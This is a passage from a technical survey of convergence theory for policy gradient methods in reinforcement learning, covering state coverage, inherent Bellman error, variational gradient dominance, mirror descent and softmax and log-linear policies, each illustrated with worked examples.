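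How much this matters also depends on how far apart the states are. In a random MDP with ten states, where every state is reachable from every other and rewards are plentiful, Koren and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient did almost as well as their method, which looks several steps ahead.

### Weaker assumptions

Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a softmax table converges to the optimum if ρ gives every state positive probability, and asked whether this condition is necessary. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example where it is, an MDP in which each state leads only to itself. If ρ leaves out one state, the gradient with respect to the policy in that state is always zero, so the policy there never improves. The example is limited, because the policy still attains the lowest possible cost from ρ and fails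 only for starting states that never occur. The paper leaves open whether the condition is necessary in unichain MDPs, in which every policy has a single recurrent class of states.

Several recent results replace the condition on ρ by one on the dynamics:

- Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, study the common practice of sampling states from a distribution other than the discounted occupancy. For tabular policies, they prove convergence to the global optimum despite the biased gradient. Coverage comes from the assumption that, under every policy, each state can be reached from every other.
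- *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) makes this assumption for one deterministic optimal policy only. Any policy that gives every action positive probability then also visits every state. The paper uses this to analyse algorithms that keep exploring actions, which vanilla policy gradient need not do.
- *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) assumes only that some policy connects all the states. The paper shows that no algorithm learning from a single unbroken run could otherwise visit every state infinitely often. Its method is an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a Q-function alongside the policy, and not REINFORCE.

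These conditions guarantee that the policy visits every state, but not that it visits each one often. In the first chain, the uniform policy can reach any state from any other, but in the long run it is in state 10 for only about one step in 88,600. A bound that depends on the smallest visiting frequency can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient dominance condition implicitly assumes a bounded coverage ratio, and they leave open how far this assumption can be relaxed. No proof could remove the assumption altogether for vanilla policy gradient, because the chain with the costly middle has a local minimum at "always left".

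Changing the update can help. Koren and colleagues replace the Q-function in the gradient with the value of acting optimally for m steps and then following the current policy. They prove that the set of stationary points never grows as m increases. On a five-state chain with a fixed start, their method escapes once m is at least 4. But computing the m-step value requires a model of the transitions, and suboptimal stationary points can remain when m is finite. DeWeese and Qu's k-step gradient also has bounds that do not depend on the coverage ratio.

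Good coverage of states does not ensure good coverage of actions. The inequality d_π ≥ (1 − γ)ρ gives a lower bound on the visits to each state throughout training, but there is no such bound on the probability of each action. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) constructs a problem with a single state, where state coverage is perfect. The initial softmax policy needs at most six tries on average to find the best action. Under REINFORCE with exact gradients, the expected reward rises, but the probability of the best action first falls to an exponentially small value. The method then needs exponentially many steps in 1/√ε to come within ε of the optimum.

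Penalizing movement away from the initial policy does not prevent the collapse. Huang and colleagues obtain polynomial guarantees for softmax policies with fixed features by repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy.

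## Policy classes that are not closed under improvement

Even when ρ covers every state, the theorems of Bhandari and Russo still require the policy class to contain the improved version of each of its policies. Some researchers weaken this requirement by measuring how far a class is from being closed and bounding the loss at a stationary point in terms of that distance. Others weaken it by seeking only the best policy in the class instead of a global optimum.

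### The inherent Bellman error

Bhandari and Russo replace closure (Condition 1) by a condition that allows some slack. Condition 5 requires a number ε ≥ 0 such that, for every policy π in the class,

min over π⁺ in the class of B_π(π⁺) ≤ min over all policies π′ of B_π(π′) + ε.

The smallest such ε is the inherent Bellman error of the class. It is the largest loss that restricting a single improvement step to the class can cause, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. A closed class has ε = 0.

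Theorem 5 keeps Conditions 0 and 2.A and replaces closure by Condition 5. Every stationary point θ then satisfies

V(π_θ) − V(π⋆) ≤ κε/(1 − γ)².

(Bhandari and Russo state the bound for the average cost per step, which removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ).) The proof follows that of Theorem 1 and changes one line. At a stationary point, Condition 2.A implies that π = π_θ minimizes its own one-step objective over the class. By Condition 5, no policy at all can lower that objective by more than ε, so

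Σ_s d_π(s) [ V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s) ] ≤ ε.

As in the proof of Theorem 2, replacing d_π by ρ introduces a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the definition of κ introduces a further factor of κ/(1 − γ).

In the two-state problem with γ = 0.8, the average Bellman error at "always left" (θ = 0) is 0.096. The optimal policy spends 0.88 of its discounted time in the right state, and ρ gives that state probability 0.4, so κ is at most 0.88/0.4 = 2.2. The bound on the optimality gap is therefore 2.2 × 0.096/0.04 = 5.28, and the true gap is 5.4 − 1.2 = 4.2.

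This calculation uses only the error at the stationary point, which is enough for the proof. The inherent Bellman error of the whole class is larger. As θ rises from 0, the error grows from 0.096 to 0.673 at the top of the hump, θ = 0.325, and then falls to zero at θ = 0.75. With ε = 0.673 the bound becomes 37, although no policy in this problem has a cost above 10. Theorem 5 is therefore uninformative here if only the inherent Bellman error of the class is known.

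A small error does not imply a small loss either. With γ = 0.99, the error at "always left" is only 0.004, because the policy spends 0.4% of its time in the right state and could save about 1 there. The bound is 100.4 and the true gap is 99.2. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is therefore not an artefact of the proof when ε is the error at the stationary point.

Bhandari and Russo expect expressive classes, such as deep networks, kernel methods and fine state aggregation, to be approximately closed. Sherman and colleagues are more doubtful. A richer class contains better approximations to each improvement step, but it must also approximate the improvement steps of the new policies it contains. The two-state problem shows both effects. If θ is restricted to [0.75, 1], the class is closed, because "right" is then the better action in both states. Extending the range to [0, 1] raises the inherent Bellman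 error from zero to 0.673, and giving each state its own probability brings it back to zero. The class of all policies is always closed, but in a large problem no network of reasonable size comes close to representing it.

### Local optima in a convex class

A guarantee of this kind predates Bhandari and Russo's work. Scherrer and Geist (2013), in *Policy Search*, studied local search in a convex policy class with finitely many actions. They call π a δ-local optimum if, for every π′ in the class, the cost of (1 − α)π + απ′ decreases at a rate of at most δ at α = 0.

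Their first theorem states that π is a δ-local optimum exactly when no policy in the class lowers the one-step objective B_π by more than (1 − γ)δ. The proof is short. Let π_α be the mixture. Its actions follow π′ with probability α and π otherwise, so T_π_α V_π − V_π = α(T_π′ V_π − V_π). The performance difference lemma then gives

V(π_α) − V(π) = α/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π_α(s) [ (T_π′ V_π)(s) − V_π(s) ].

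Dividing by α and letting α go to zero replaces d_π_α by d_π, and the right-hand side becomes (B_π(π′) − B_π(π))/(1 − γ).

If the policy class is not convex, a point π_α on the segment between two of its policies may lie outside the class, and the definition of a local optimum then makes no sense. When the class is convex, the one-step objective is a linear function on a convex set, so it has no suboptimal stationary points and Condition 2.A holds automatically for a search over the action probabilities. Bhandari and Russo had to assume Condition 2.A because they search over parameters, and it may be impossible to move along the segment by changing the parameters slightly. With this assumption, their theorem covers threshold policies, deterministic policies and continuous actions.

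The resulting guarantee allows a different start distribution μ for judging the policy from the distribution ρ used in the search. A δ-local optimum has an optimality gap under μ of at most

1/(1 − γ) · max_s [ d⋆_μ(s)/ρ(s) ] · ( ε/(1 − γ) + δ ),

where d⋆_μ is the occupancy of an optimal policy started from μ. Scherrer and Geist call their error term the greedy complexity of the class. It is the largest loss, over all policies in the class, from restricting the improvement step to the class, which makes it the same number as the inherent Bellman error. With μ = ρ and δ = 0, the guarantee is Theorem 5 with the coverage ratio in place of κ. For a closed class ε is zero, so every exact local optimum is global if ρ covers all states. Scherrer and Geist thus had the conclusion of the 2019 theorem for finitely many actions and convex classes six years earlier, without its treatment of parameters.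 The tolerance δ is also useful, because an algorithm that stops after finitely many steps rarely reaches an exact stationary point.

The same argument works with any policy in place of the optimal one. Given an acceptable controller, an engineer can run it, use the distribution of states it visits as ρ, and start the policy search from states drawn from ρ. The coverage ratio is then 1, and the bound limits how much worse than that controller a local optimum can be.

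Scherrer and Geist also point out a drawback of convexity when they compare local search with direct policy iteration, which at each round replaces the policy with the best one-step policy it can find and can restrict itself to deterministic policies. Adding all mixtures to a deterministic class does not make any improvement step easier, because the one-step objective is linear and some unmixed policy always minimizes it. But the inherent Bellman error then also has to account for improvement steps that start from the mixtures. In the two-state problem, this error is 0.096 for the class that contains only "always left" and "always right", and 0.673 for its convex hull, the class of all θ in [0, 1].

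Local search requires weaker coverage than direct policy iteration. The bound for direct policy iteration contains a coefficient that compares ρ with the states reachable under any policy. If N actions lead from the start state to N different states, any ρ gives at least one of these states probability at most 1/N, so the coefficient grows with N. The ratio in the bound for local search involves only the states that an optimal policy visits, and ρ can match these.

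### Gradient dominance within the class

These bounds measure the distance to the global optimum, which a restricted class may not contain. Sherman and colleagues instead compare a policy with the best in its class, and they make an assumption about the cost function directly. A class satisfies variational gradient dominance with constants C and b if, for every policy π in it,

V(π) − min over the class of V ≤ C · max over π̃ in the class of ⟨∇V(π), π − π̃⟩ + b.

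Here ∇V(π) is the gradient with respect to the action probabilities, so the maximum is the largest first-order decrease in cost from moving in a straight line towards another policy in the class. The constant b is an error floor, and with b = 0 the condition is gradient dominance of degree one within the class. Every class satisfies the condition if b is large enough, so its usefulness depends on the constants. In the two-state problem, the largest first-order decrease is zero at the top of the hump, where the cost is 5.47 above the best in class, so b must be at least 5.47 whatever C is.

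Closure implies the condition, and approximate closure implies it with a positive floor. Let π_b be the best policy in the class and d_b its occupancy, and let κ′ be the largest ratio of d_b(s) to ρ(s). The performance difference lemma, and the fact that T minimizes over all actions, give

V(π) − V(π_b) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_b(s) [ V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s) ].

The bracket is never negative, so replacing d_b by d_π costs at most a factor of κ′/(1 − γ). The average Bellman error under d_π is at most ε plus the largest saving in the one-step objective within the class, by the definition of ε. That saving is (1 − γ) times the first-order saving in V, by the policy gradient theorem. Together,

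V(π) − V(π_b) ≤ κ′/(1 − γ) · max over π̃ of ⟨∇V(π), π − π̃⟩ + κ′ε/(1 − γ)².

The improved policy within the class shows that the first-order saving is large. The floor on b has the same form as the bound in Theorem 5 and is just as conservative. For the two-state class the floor is 37, but b = 5.47 is enough.

Sherman and colleagues prove a second version for the closure conditions common in work on mirror descent. These conditions concern an improvement step with a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. As the step size grows, the penalty weakens and the step approaches full improvement, so the policy it produces can again serve as the witness. In this version the floor grows with the square root of the approximation error.

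The converse fails in the earlier problem with a central state and two outer states. If α is the probability of the first action, which is the same in every state, the total cost from the centre is

γ/(1 − γ²) · (α² + (1 − α)²).

This is convex in α, so the class satisfies the condition with C = 1 and b = 0, although it is not closed under improvement. Sherman and colleagues calculate that, for this problem, an existing closure-based guarantee allows an optimality gap of at least 10/(1 − γ) when γ is at least 0.99 and almost every run starts at the centre. At γ = 0.99 that is 1,000, about twenty times the largest possible total cost, since a cost can arise at most every second step.

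Policy gradient can converge to the best policy in the class and still be far from optimal. At γ = 0.99, the best policy in this class, α = 1/2, has a cost of about 24.9 starting from the centre, while a policy that can distinguish the outer states has zero cost. Gradient dominance within the class does not bound this gap, which depends on the choice of class.

### Mirror descent and its rates

The algorithm that Sherman and colleagues analyse is policy mirror descent. From the current policy π, it moves to the policy π′ in the class that minimizes

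Σ_s d_π(s) [ Σ_a π′(a|s) Q_π(s, a) + (1/η) D(π′(·|s), π(·|s)) ],

where η is a step size and D measures the distance between two sets of action probabilities. With Euclidean regularisation, D is half the squared Euclidean distance. With entropy regularisation, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Their theorem assumes a convex class that satisfies variational gradient dominance. For costs between 0 and 1 and exact updates, the gap to the best in class after k updates is at most b plus a term of order

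C²|A|^{3/2}/((1 − γ)³ k^{2/3})

with Euclidean regularisation. With entropy regularisation, k^{2/7} replaces k^{2/3}. Halving this term takes about 3 times as many updates in the Euclidean case and about 11 times as many in the entropy case. Neither rate depends on the number of states.

The result does not depend on the number of states because of how the proof measures the distance between policies. Analyses of gradient methods need to bound the error of the linear approximation to V. Earlier analyses bounded it by the squared distance between the two policies summed over all states, which can grow in proportion to |S|. Sherman and colleagues bound it by the squared distance averaged over the states that the current policy visits. An average of squared distances between probability vectors is at most 2, however many states there are. The algorithm's penalty uses the same average, so the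 penalty controls the approximation error.

This bound contains the factor 1/√x, where x is the smallest action probability under the current policy, so it grows as x shrinks. The factor is necessary because a policy may take some action so rarely that it almost never reaches the state the action leads to. A new policy that takes the action more often will spend time in that state, but a distance weighted by the old policy's visits gives little weight to changes in behaviour there.

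The algorithm therefore mixes a small share x of uniformly random actions into every policy, and the size of x explains the exponents. The mixing adds an error proportional to x. In the Euclidean case the optimisation error is proportional to 1/(k√x), which is of the same order as the mixing error when x = k^{−2/3}. The gradient of the entropy penalty changes rapidly when a probability is near zero, which adds a factor of 1/x² and makes the optimisation error proportional to 1/(k x^{5/2}). The two errors then balance at x = k^{−2/7}.

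### Mirror descent compared with vanilla policy gradient

Mirror descent chooses its next policy by solving an optimisation problem over the class, while vanilla policy gradient takes one gradient step in the parameters. The two are closely related only when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. In that case, projected gradient descent and mirror descent both minimise the linear approximation to V plus a squared distance summed over states, but projected gradient descent weights all states equally, while mirror descent weights them by d_π.

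If the class contains every policy, both problems separate into one problem per state. The two updates then agree only up to a step size that differs between states, although Sherman and colleagues call them equivalent. The vanilla step in a state, unlike the mirror descent step, is proportional to how often the policy visits that state. In the workshop at "never maintain", vanilla policy gradient raises the maintenance probability of a worn machine 19 times as fast as that of a good one. Euclidean mirror descent raises both at the same speed, because maintenance has the same advantage in both states.

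Vanilla policy gradient and Euclidean mirror descent make the same update, up to a rescaling of the step size, if the policy uses the same action probabilities in every state. The distance between two such policies is equal in all states, so weighting it by visits only rescales it. Both methods therefore get stuck at "always left" in the two-state problem.

For other parameterisations, the mirror descent theorem does not describe vanilla policy gradient, but gradient dominance still bounds the suboptimality of a stationary point. Suppose that small changes of θ can move the policy in a straight line towards any other policy in the class. At a stationary point, no such move lowers the cost to first order, so the maximum in the definition of gradient dominance is zero and the policy's cost is within b of the lowest in the class. This argument does not require the class to be closed under policy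 improvement, but it does require these straight-line moves, which log-linear and neural classes generally do not allow.

Gradient dominance is a weaker assumption than closure under policy improvement with coverage. But the mirror descent theorem also needs a convex policy class, so Sherman and colleagues call the two sets of assumptions incomparable.

### Removing convexity by keeping old policies

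A later paper partly removes the convexity assumption. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, reanalyse conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002. At round k it finds the policy in the class with the lowest one-step objective, and then moves only part of the way towards it:

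π_{k+1} = (1 − η_k)π_k + η_k π̃_{k+1}.

This is the Frank-Wolfe method from convex optimisation, which repeatedly minimizes a linear approximation over a set and takes a partial step towards the minimizer. The original analysis chose each step to maximise the guaranteed improvement and proved a gap of order 1/√K after K rounds for closed classes with good coverage. With steps η_k = 2C/(k + 2) and variational gradient dominance, the new bound is

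8(2C² + 1)/((1 − γ)³K) + 2Cε₁ + b,

where ε₁ is the error in minimizing the linear approximation to V at each round.

In the three-state problem, policy iteration restricted to the class alternates forever between the two worst policies, because the best one-step policy from α = 1 is α = 0, and from α = 0 it is α = 1. Conservative policy iteration with C = 1 takes only partial steps. It goes from α = 1 to 0.33, 0.67, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.43, and converges to the best policy, α = 1/2.

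The class need not be convex because the algorithm does not require the mixture to belong to it. The algorithm stores every policy it has found and, in each state, picks one at random according to the mixture weights. With neural networks, this means keeping one network per round in memory, which Sherman and colleagues consider impractical. Their variant fits a single policy from the class to each mixture, so it needs at most two networks at a time. They assume a convex class again for this variant because a non-convex class may contain no policy close to the mixture. The variant's convergence rate also slows to K^{−2/3}. Their other two algorithms, a steepest descent method and mirror descent, need a convex class too.

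The result without convexity also needs a stronger reading of gradient dominance than its statement suggests. The definition covers policies in the class, but the algorithm passes through mixtures outside it, and the condition has to hold there too. Suppose a controller chooses left or right three times and then pays a cost that depends only on the number of rights: 3 for none, 1 for one, 5 for two and 0 for three. Let the class consist of "always left" and "always right". At "always left" the gap is 3 and the first-order saving from moving towards "always right" is 6, so the class satisfies the definition with C = 1/2 and b = 0. A mixture that plays right with probability θ costs

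3(1 − θ)³ + 3θ(1 − θ)² + 15θ²(1 − θ),

which has a local minimum of about 2.39 at θ = 0.237. With the prescribed steps, conservative policy iteration goes from θ = 0 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/3 and 2/7, and converges to that local minimum instead of to the free policy "always right". Convexity of the class would have excluded this example, because the mixtures would then belong to the class and violate the condition.

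### Estimating the constant in practice

Closure and coverage are hard to check in large problems, but Sherman and colleagues could estimate C during training. They ran Euclidean mirror descent with neural network policies on two small control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, and on simplified versions of the arcade games Space Invaders and Breakout, with ten random seeds each. To estimate C at each update, they trained a second network to find the largest first-order improvement and divided the current gap by it. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged.

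The gap in these estimates is the distance to the lowest cost the same run reached, because the best cost in the class is unknown. On CartPole and Acrobot, every run reached the global minimum. On the two arcade games, a run could end at a local optimum, and in the estimate the remaining loss then becomes part of b, whose size the experiments do not measure.

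## Softmax policies with tables and with features

Usually, the best softmax policy lies at infinite parameter values and no finite parameter value is stationary, so a theorem about stationary points is of little use for analyzing descent. The analysis must also show where the parameters go as they grow and how fast the cost falls along the way.

### A gradient that fades

With a separate parameter θ_{s,a} for each state and action, the policy gradient theorem takes a simple form:

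∂V/∂θ_{s,a} = 1/(1 − γ) · d_π(s) · π(a|s) · A_π(s, a).

Because of the factor π(a|s), the gradient in an action's parameter is tiny when the policy rarely takes that action, even if its large negative advantage means that taking it would greatly lower the cost. A bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, shows this without the dynamics. Suppose its two actions have costs 0 and 1, and let p be the probability of the action with cost 0. The gap to the optimum is 1 − p, and the gradient has length √2 · p(1 − p). The last column gives the number of descent steps of size 0.4 needed to raise p to 1/2.

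| Probability of the free action | Gap to the optimum | Length of the gradient | Steps to reach 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.127 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.014 | about 140 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00014 | about 12,500 |

The gradient also shrinks near the optimum, because the worse action then has a small probability. Raising the better action's probability from 1/2 to 0.99 takes about as many steps as raising it from 0.01 to 1/2, and after many steps the gap is roughly 1/(2ηt), where η is the step size and t is the number of steps.

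The workshop behaves the same way. If the owner maintains the machine half the time in both states, the total cost is 15, the gap is 4 and the softmax gradient has length 2. Lowering this to 1% of the time nearly doubles the gap to 7.9 but shrinks the gradient to 0.11.

### Non-uniform gradient dominance

Agarwal and colleagues' proof that descent on a softmax table converges to the optimum gives no rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* supplied one by means of a weaker kind of gradient dominance, whose constant depends on the current policy. For a bandit with a single best action a⋆, the inequality is

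‖∇V(θ)‖ ≥ π_θ(a⋆) · (V(θ) − V⋆).

The inequality holds because the a⋆ component of the gradient is π_θ(a⋆) times the difference between the cost of a⋆ and the average cost, and the absolute value of this component equals the right-hand side. The inequality is called "non-uniform" because of the factor π_θ(a⋆). This factor cannot be removed, because in the two-action bandit the gradient's length is exactly √2 times the right-hand side.

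The rate follows from this inequality and smoothness. With costs between 0 and 1, the objective is 5/2-smooth, so a step of size 2/5 lowers the cost by at least ‖∇V‖²/5. Let δ be the current gap and c the smallest probability that a⋆ has had so far. Each step lowers δ by at least c²δ²/5, which raises 1/δ by at least c²/5. After t steps, the gap is at most 5/(c²t).

Here the lower bound on the squared gradient is proportional to δ², rather than to δ as in quadratic gradient dominance, so the fraction of the gap that each step is guaranteed to close shrinks as the gap does. The same paper proves a matching lower bound of order 1/t, so a better proof could improve only the constants.

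The bound is useful only if c does not shrink to zero. It does not, because the result of Agarwal and colleagues implies that the probability of a⋆ is positive at every step and tends to 1, so it has a positive minimum. If descent starts from the uniform policy over K actions, the probability of a⋆ never falls below 1/K, and the gap is at most 5K²/t. From other starting points the minimum can be much smaller. With costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the paper compares the initial probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). The two policies have nearly the same cost, but descent converges quickly from the first. From the second, the first step raises the score of the second-best action more than four times as much as that of the best, so the policy moves toward the wrong action and has to move away from it later, when the gradient is weak.

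For a general MDP, *On the Global Convergence Rates* proves the same kind of inequality, which *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) restates as

‖∇V(θ)‖ ≥ (1/√|S|) · min_s π_θ(a⋆(s)|s) · (V(θ) − V⋆) / max_s [d_π⋆(s)/d_π(s)],

where a⋆(s) is the optimal action in state s. To derive it, keep only the components of the gradient that belong to the optimal actions. The performance difference lemma expresses the gap as the average advantage of these actions over the states that π⋆ visits, and the largest ratio of d_π⋆ to d_π converts that average to the states that π visits. Coverage of states and coverage of actions thus enter as separate factors. The resulting rate is again of order 1/t when ρ covers every state.

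### Entropy regularisation

Adding the penalty that Bhandari and Russo use for tabular problems improves the rate. Up to a constant, this penalty is an extra cost of τ log π(a|s) per step. The best policy for the penalised problem chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(−Q(s, a)/τ). These probabilities are all positive, so the optimum lies at finite parameters. *On the Global Convergence Rates* proves that gradient descent approaches this optimum at a rate of e^{−Ct} for some C > 0. The corresponding inequality bounds the gap by a constant times the squared gradient norm, as in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The bound weakens as the smallest action probability falls.

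Exponential convergence can still be slow when the penalty is small, because a small penalty barely changes the problem. In the two-action bandit, let x be the difference between the two parameters. Under continuous-time descent, x changes at the rate 2p(1 − p)(1 − τx), so near the optimum x = 1/τ, the remaining distance shrinks at the rate 2p(1 − p)τ. With τ = 1 this rate is 0.39, but the free action has a probability of only 0.73 at the optimum. With τ = 0.1 the probability is 0.99995 and the rate is 0.000009.

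The same kind of analysis works for other maps from scores to probabilities. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) replaces the softmax and the entropy penalty with a matched pair of alternatives and proves a non-uniform inequality for them by bounding the gap and the gradient in terms of the same vector.

### An exponential lower bound

The 1/t rate hides its constant, which depends on how small the probability of an optimal action becomes during descent. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that this constant can be enormous even under favourable conditions. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, and ρ is uniform over the states, so the coverage ratio is at most |S|. For γ above 0.96 and any step size η below (1 − γ)²/5, they construct an MDP with rewards between −1 and 1 and at most three actions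 per state. Softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^{2^{c₂/(1−γ)}}

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The MDP is a chain of key states, each coupled with many auxiliary states, and the number of key states is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The first two key states take at least |S|/η steps to get close to their optimal values. Each later key state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the key state two places before it. Leaving out constant factors, if one key state takes a million steps, the one two places later takes at least a billion, and the one two places after that about 3 × 10¹³. The two-action bandit suggests how these delays can build up. If the right action in a state looks bad until other states have improved, its probability falls in the meantime, and the time needed to restore it is inversely proportional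 to its lowest value.

This lower bound is consistent with the convergence theorem, since descent on the chain eventually reaches the optimum. It is also a worst-case result that needs at least a constant times (1 − γ)^{−6} states. That factor is 244 million at γ = 0.96, and Li and colleagues do not give the constants. The result rules out a general guarantee for vanilla policy gradient with softmax tables that is polynomial in the number of states and in 1/(1 − γ). Natural policy gradient has such a guarantee.

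### Features in a one-state problem

A log-linear policy replaces the table with a feature vector x_a for each action (in an MDP, for each state and action) and sets π_θ(a) proportional to exp(x_a · θ). With fewer features than actions, one step of descent changes many scores at once, which can lead to bad outcomes even in a bandit. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether vanilla policy gradient converges to the optimum when the costs are exactly linear in the features.

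Mei, Dai and colleagues, in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2023, showed that it need not. Their example has three actions with these features and costs:

| Action | Feature vector | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −2) | −4 |
| 2 | (−10, 4) | −2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 |

The cost of each action is the first feature plus twice the second, so a linear function represents it exactly. Suppose that at some point action 1 is less than half as likely as action 3, and action 2 is more than three times as likely as action 3. This holds, for example, at θ = (0, 0.4), where the probabilities are about 0.07, 0.72 and 0.22. A short calculation shows that the next step lowers θ₁ and raises θ₂, whatever the step size. The ratio of action 1's probability to action 3's, e^{−3θ₂}, therefore falls, and the ratio of action 2's to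 action 3's, e^{−10θ₁+3θ₂}, rises. Both conditions still hold after the step, so by induction they hold after every later step. The probability of action 1, the best action, stays below 1/9, and the expected cost never goes below −2, although action 1 has cost −4.

The expected cost has no stationary point at any finite θ, because moving in the direction (−1, −2) lowers it at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under the current policy, which is positive. But as the parameters grow, the policy concentrates on action 2, and the variance tends to zero, so the gradient's component in that direction vanishes. A theorem that says "every stationary point is optimal" is therefore true here but does not ensure that policy gradient reaches an optimal policy.

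### Whether the features preserve the order of the costs

The usual measure of feature quality is the approximation error, the distance between the costs and their best linear fit. Mei and colleagues gave three sets of features for a bandit with costs of −9, −8, −7 and −6, using the same four vectors in a different order for each set.

| Set | Features of actions 1 to 4 | Approximation error | Vanilla | Natural |
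|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.2 | optimal | optimal |
| B | (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.3 | can end at action 2 | optimal |
| C | (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.6 | optimal | can end at action 2 |

The errors are almost equal, and all are far larger than 3, the largest possible gap between two policies, so they do not predict which method succeeds.

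For vanilla policy gradient, Mei and colleagues pointed instead to whether the features preserve the order of the actions, meaning that some linear function of the features ranks the actions as the costs do. In set A, the sum of the two features gives −2, −1, 1 and 2, which is the right order. In set C, three times the first feature plus the second gives −3, −2, 1 and 6, which is also right. No linear function works for set B. Ranking action 1 ahead of action 2 requires a positive weight on the second feature, and ranking action 3 ahead of action 4 requires a positive weight on the first. But when both weights are positive, action 3 comes before action 2, which is wrong.

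Drawing the feature vectors as corners of a quadrilateral shows why. When θ is large, the policy almost always takes the action whose corner lies furthest in the direction of θ, and turning θ moves the policy to a neighbouring corner. In set B, the neighbours of action 2 are actions 3 and 4, which both have higher costs, so descent cannot leave action 2 along a path that lowers the cost throughout. In sets A and C, every action except the best has a neighbour with a lower cost.

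Natural policy gradient changes the scores at every step by a multiple of the best linear fit to the costs, so its condition is different. It converges to the optimum from every starting point exactly when the fitted cost is lowest for the best action. The fitted cost is lowest for action 1 in sets A and B but for action 2 in set C. When natural policy gradient succeeds, it is much faster than vanilla policy gradient. On set A, with the same starting point and step size, Mei and colleagues ran it for 85 steps and vanilla policy gradient for 8.5 million.

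Preserving the order is not enough, since the three-action example with exactly linear costs preserves it too. Mei and colleagues therefore added a second condition, non-domination, which requires x_i · x_i to be larger than x_i · x_j for every action i and every other action j. The three-action example violates it because x₃ · x₃ is 1 and x₃ · x₂ is 4. They stated as a theorem that the two conditions together guarantee convergence to the optimum from any starting point.

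Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* that this theorem is wrong, and that the researchers who published it found a counterexample. The three-action example also becomes a counterexample if we add (6, 0) to every feature. Adding the same vector to every feature changes all scores by the same amount, so the policies and the gradient stay the same. The new features, (6, −2), (−4, 4) and (6, 1), satisfy non-domination and still preserve the order, but descent takes the same steps as before and fails in the same way.

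The corrected condition uses only differences between features, which such a shift leaves unchanged. For three actions in order of increasing cost, Lin and colleagues require, besides preservation of the order, that

(x₂ − x₃) · (x₁ − x₃) > 0.

In the drawing, the angle at the worst action's corner must be acute. In the failing example the product is −9.

Their proof rules out the wrong limits. Order preservation and a small enough step size ensure that the expected cost falls at every step and that the policy tends to a single action. That action cannot be action 3, the worst, because the initial policy already has a lower expected cost. If it were action 2, the angle condition would make the ratio of π(a₁) to π(a₃) grow at every step, and Lin and colleagues show that it would grow without bound. Once the ratio was large enough, the policy's expected cost would be below the cost of action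 2. Since the expected cost never rises, it could not then tend to the cost of action 2.

For more than three actions, the condition covers all triples. Whenever action i is better than actions j and k, the product (x_i − x_j) · (x₁ − x_k) must not be negative, and it must be positive if i is the best action or if j = k. Set A and the softmax table both satisfy this condition. When it holds, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as it does for tables, with a constant that can again be very large.

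These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Mei and colleagues give a bandit with six actions whose features do not preserve the order, and vanilla policy gradient still reached the optimum in a simulation. Checking the conditions also requires knowing the ranking of the actions by cost, which a learner does not know at the start.

The main limitation is that both papers treat only bandits and leave MDPs open. In an MDP, the current policy's Q-values replace the fixed costs, so the order that the features must preserve can change during descent. The states also share parameters, so a step that improves the policy in one state may worsen it in another. Mei and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to preserve the order of the optimal Q-values in every state, but their argument applies only once the policy is close to optimal.

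### Log-linear policies in general MDPs

*Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves convergence for log-linear policies in MDPs whose states and actions may both be continuous. The result uses an entropy penalty and assumes that the features can represent the Q-function of every policy.

The actions form a compact set with a reference probability distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution on an interval. The policy's density relative to μ is proportional to exp(g(s, a) · θ), where the feature vector g(s, a) has length at most 1. The cost of each step is c(s, a), which lies between −1 and 1, plus τ times the logarithm of this density. The logarithmic term penalizes policies far from μ, and its average over the policy's actions in each state is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy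 from μ. The method is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

The main assumption is realizability. For every policy π whose log-density is bounded, there must be a parameter w_π and a function b_π of the state alone such that

g(s, a) · w_π + b_π(s) = −Q_π(s, a)/τ.

The assumption allows the function b_π because adding the same number to all scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged. It plays the same role as closure does for Bhandari and Russo. With the penalty, the policy improvement step gives each action a density proportional to exp(−Q_π(s, a)/τ), which is the log-linear policy with parameter w_π. Linear MDPs satisfy the assumption, as do regularised softmax tables, which have a feature for every state and action.

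### From realizability to gradient dominance

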